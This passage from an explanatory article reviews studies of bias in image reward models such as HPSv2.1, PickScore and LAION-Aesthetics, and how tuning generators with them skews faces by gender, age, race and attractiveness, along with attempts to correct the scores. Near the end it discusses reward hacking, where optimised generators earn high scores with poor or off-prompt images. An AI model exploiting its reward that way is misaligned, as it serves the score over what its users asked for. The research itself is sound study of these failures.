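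The matched images were themselves generated, which complicates the interpretation. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) lightened and darkened only the skin in 210 real photographs. LAION-Aesthetics (a widely used predictor of visual appeal) and PickScore generally gave the edited photographs lower scores whether the skin was lightened or darkened, and scores fell about as much when Xu changed the background instead. The scores seemed to depend more on whether pixels had been altered than on skin tone. On generated faces, however, LAION-Aesthetics strongly favoured darker skin, which Xu attributes to other differences in how the generator renders light and dark skin.

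That is a good reason not to infer a general racial preference from generated images. It is less reassuring for someone steering a generator, because the reward model then scores generated images. If lighting or sharpness varies with skin tone in those images, favouring one also changes the other. However, Xu's results don't explain why faces turned White, because picking the best of four generated faces with HPS moved the choice towards darker skin. Race also involves hair and facial features, not only skin lightness, and Xu says the study neither confirms nor refutes the findings on race.

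Scores like these also influence generators earlier, through their training data. Developers used LAION-Aesthetics to select images for Stable Diffusion. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) found that a high cut-off was more likely to keep images whose captions mention women, and to remove those that mention men or LGBTQ+ people. By contrast, OpenAI's safety filters reduced the share of women in the data for DALL·E 2.

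### The pull towards attractive faces

Mannering and colleagues traced another association back to the people who supply the preferences. They had 47 participants rank sets of four faces and then rate how attractive each face was. The participants believed that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Comparing only the real photographs removes most differences in image quality, yet participants still tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive, even when the instructions asked only about fidelity and quality. The tendency was stronger when the instructions asked for aesthetic preference.

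In a simulation, attractive generated faces ended 124 Elo points ahead of less attractive real ones, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. When the real faces were the more attractive ones, they won about 52%. The gap in attractiveness was 34 points on a 100-point scale in the first case but only 10 in the second, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so their rankings may have influenced their ratings.

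The reward models also tend to give attractive people higher scores. The researchers edited 100 faces along each of 40 attributes and correlated the strength of the edit with the score. For "attractive", the correlation was 0.68 with HPSv2.1, 0.64 with PickScore and 0.30 with ImageReward. Attractiveness wasn't among the five attributes most closely correlated with CLIP's score, which suggests that the link arose when developers fine-tuned CLIP on human preferences. Edits for attractiveness can change other features, but HPSv3, a newer version trained partly on real photographs, also gave higher scores to attractive people in two sets of unedited photographs, with a correlation of 0.35 in each.

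These associations can push an image toward the opposite of what its prompt asks for, even though the score is supposed to measure how well the image fits the prompt. The researchers asked PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face" and ran ReNO with HPSv2.1 for 20 steps. Average predicted attractiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87 across 5,000 images. With another generator, SDXL-Turbo, it rose from 0.49 to 0.69.

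The PixArt-α images ended with scores about seven standard deviations above their original average. If scores were still normally distributed that far out, a gap of 0.2 standard deviations between the average scores of two equally common groups would give the favoured group about 80% of the images.

Predicted attractiveness is a rough measure. The predictor matches human labels for only 81% of real celebrity photographs, and such networks can be less reliable for some groups. A different attractiveness classifier, used by Wei and colleagues, was wrong for 23% of women's faces and 9% of men's. Images optimised for HPSv2.1 also tend to look smooth and glossy, so part of the rise in predicted attractiveness could come from skin that looks retouched rather than from different faces.

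Optimisation also changed the people in the pictures. In 300 PixArt-α images, 61 faces went from male to female and only three from female to male. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger. Every face counted as White before and after, so this test provides no evidence about race.

Fine-tuning had similar effects. After Mannering and colleagues tuned a celebrity-face generator with PickScore, its faces were younger and more often female, and many that had not been White became White. They compared 1,000 images made from the same random seeds before and after tuning, using a classifier trained on FairFace, so the evidence for the shift towards White faces doesn't rely on CLIP to classify race. Stable Diffusion 1.5 also produced younger and more often female faces after tuning with HPSv2.1.

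The shift towards women contrasts with the occupation experiment, where ImageReward and CLIP turned many women into men. The direction of the shift depends on the reward model, and perhaps on the prompts.

### The same generator with three reward models

In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tuned one video generator separately with each of three image reward models, which makes the effect of each easier to see. Their prompts described people doing 42 everyday activities, such as baking or running. Three vision-language models labelled the gender and ethnicity of the people in the videos. Their labels agreed well with human labels, though better for gender than for ethnicity.

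The "lean" in this table is the average difference between a reward model's scores for matched pictures of men and women, in standard deviations. A positive lean means the model scores the pictures of men higher on average. The shares of men come from prompts that named an ethnic group, and the shares of White people from prompts that named neither gender nor ethnicity.

| Tuned with | Lean | Men | White people | Ethnic groups that appeared, out of seven |
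|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 90% | 89% | 4 |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% | 87% | 2 |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% | 93% | 2 |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% | 88% | 5 |

The paper measures gender skew as the share of men minus the share of women. The skew was 0.80 before tuning, rose to 0.91 with HPSv2.0, and fell to 0.23 with HPSv2.1 and 0.37 with PickScore. A reward model can therefore reduce a bias by accident if it has the opposite preference.

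Cai and colleagues conclude that the tuned generators largely inherit their reward models' biases. The generators did shift in the directions their reward models lean, and the shift towards women under HPSv2.1 and PickScore also matches the results on still faces. But a reward model's scores on matched pictures are evidently a poor guide to how much a tuned generator will change. HPSv2.1's lean is only a sixth as large as HPSv2.0's and hardly differs from plain CLIP's (−0.07), yet tuning with HPSv2.1 moved the odds of a man appearing about twice as far as tuning with HPSv2.0. Another generator, tuned with HPSv2.1 and two video-scoring networks together, moved the other way, from 88% men to 92%.

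The ethnicity results are worse than Cai and colleagues suggest. White people's share of the sample increased from 89% to 93%, and Black people disappeared from it. They write that HPSv2.1 improved the balance for White and Black people, because White people's share ended closer to an equal share. But their printed values are consistent only if an equal share is one divided by the number of groups that appeared in the videos. That number fell from four to two, so the equal share rose from 25% to 50%.

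Tuning also made the portrayals more consistent within each video. The ethnicity label was the same in all 16 sampled frames in 57% of the videos before tuning and in 83% after tuning with HPSv2.1. This consistency improves video quality, but it also means that a skewed portrayal more often lasts for the whole video.

The human votes explain less of this than one might expect. In the dataset behind HPSv2.0, people preferred pictures of men for 18 of 26 activities, and in PickScore's dataset they preferred pictures of women for 11 of 18. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 11 to 7 about half the time.

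### Correcting the score

Mannering and colleagues tried to remove the effect of attractiveness from the score. Let *S* be the original score of an image and *A* its predicted attractiveness. The corrected score *Ŝ* is

$$\hat S=S+\beta_0A+\beta_1$$

with β₀ and β₁ chosen to minimise

$$\lVert S-\hat S\rVert^2+\kappa\,I(A;\hat S)$$

The first part keeps the new score close to the old one. The second part, weighted by κ, is the mutual information between attractiveness and the new score, which is zero if knowing one doesn't help predict the other. When attractive faces get higher scores, β₀ is negative and the formula subtracts the part of the score that attractiveness predicts.

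The researchers fitted the two coefficients on 1,000 images from each generator and tested them on another 9,000. For HPSv3 on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between score and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across 20 combinations of reward model and generator, the correlation ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the correction and from −0.01 to 0.11 afterwards. Ordinary linear regression would have reduced it to about zero. The method made roughly three quarters of that adjustment in the Stable Diffusion example, because it also penalises changes to the score.

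This repair needs another attribute network, the attractiveness predictor, which has its own errors and reflects the taste of the people who labelled its training photographs. The same predictor measured the success of the correction, so some of the link with attractiveness as people judge it may remain. Correcting for race or age would require more networks.

The researchers applied the correction to finished images but didn't use it to optimise a generator. Optimisation would be a much harder test, as the "unattractive face" experiment shows. Before optimisation, the standard deviation of the PixArt-α images was 0.009 for the HPSv2.1 score and 0.14 for predicted attractiveness. With a correlation of 0.3, about the highest they measured for HPSv2.1 on generated images, the rise in attractiveness from 0.15 to 0.87 would predict a rise in score of only 0.014, but the actual rise was 0.064.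 Subtracting 0.014 would still leave the final faces with much higher scores than the original ones. A generator could also exploit the predictor's mistakes by producing faces that people consider attractive but the predictor doesn't.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, corrected HPSv2.1 without an attribute network. They noticed that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowers its score for glossy pictures. They learned a direction in the prompt's embedding instead of choosing such words by hand, shifted the embedding along it, and tuned the image generator FLUX.1 with the resulting score. The original score had made faces nearly identical, a more extreme loss of variety than attribute guidance usually causes. A measure of how alike the faces look rose from 0.280 to as much as 0.391 with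 the original score, but was 0.251 with the corrected one. The measure doesn't show which groups appear, so the faces could differ more from one another and still be mostly White.

Combining several reward models helps only sometimes. In the same experiments, adding CLIP's score to HPSv2.1 lowered the similarity of faces from 0.391 to 0.276 for the tuning method that had done worst, although the generator's artistic styles remained less varied than before tuning. With another tuning method, the similarity rose from 0.259 to 0.306. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that combinations only partly prevent generators from getting high scores with poor images. Reward models trained on similar votes may share preferences, and averaging the models won't remove those.

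Cai and colleagues instead built a deliberately biased reward model. They trained it on 2.94 million pairs of pictures, one of a woman and one of a man of the same ethnic group doing the same thing, and always labelled the woman's picture as better. Tuning the video generator with this model lowered the share of men from 90% to 65%. They chose not to train a neutral model because it would have left the existing skew in place.

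At that point the reward model is in effect a gender classifier. Like a reward for each biography about a woman, it can't encode a target of 50%, so longer or stronger tuning could push the output past an even split. Cai and colleagues suggest adjusting the mix of preferred men and women in the training pairs until the output balances, but they tested only the two extremes.
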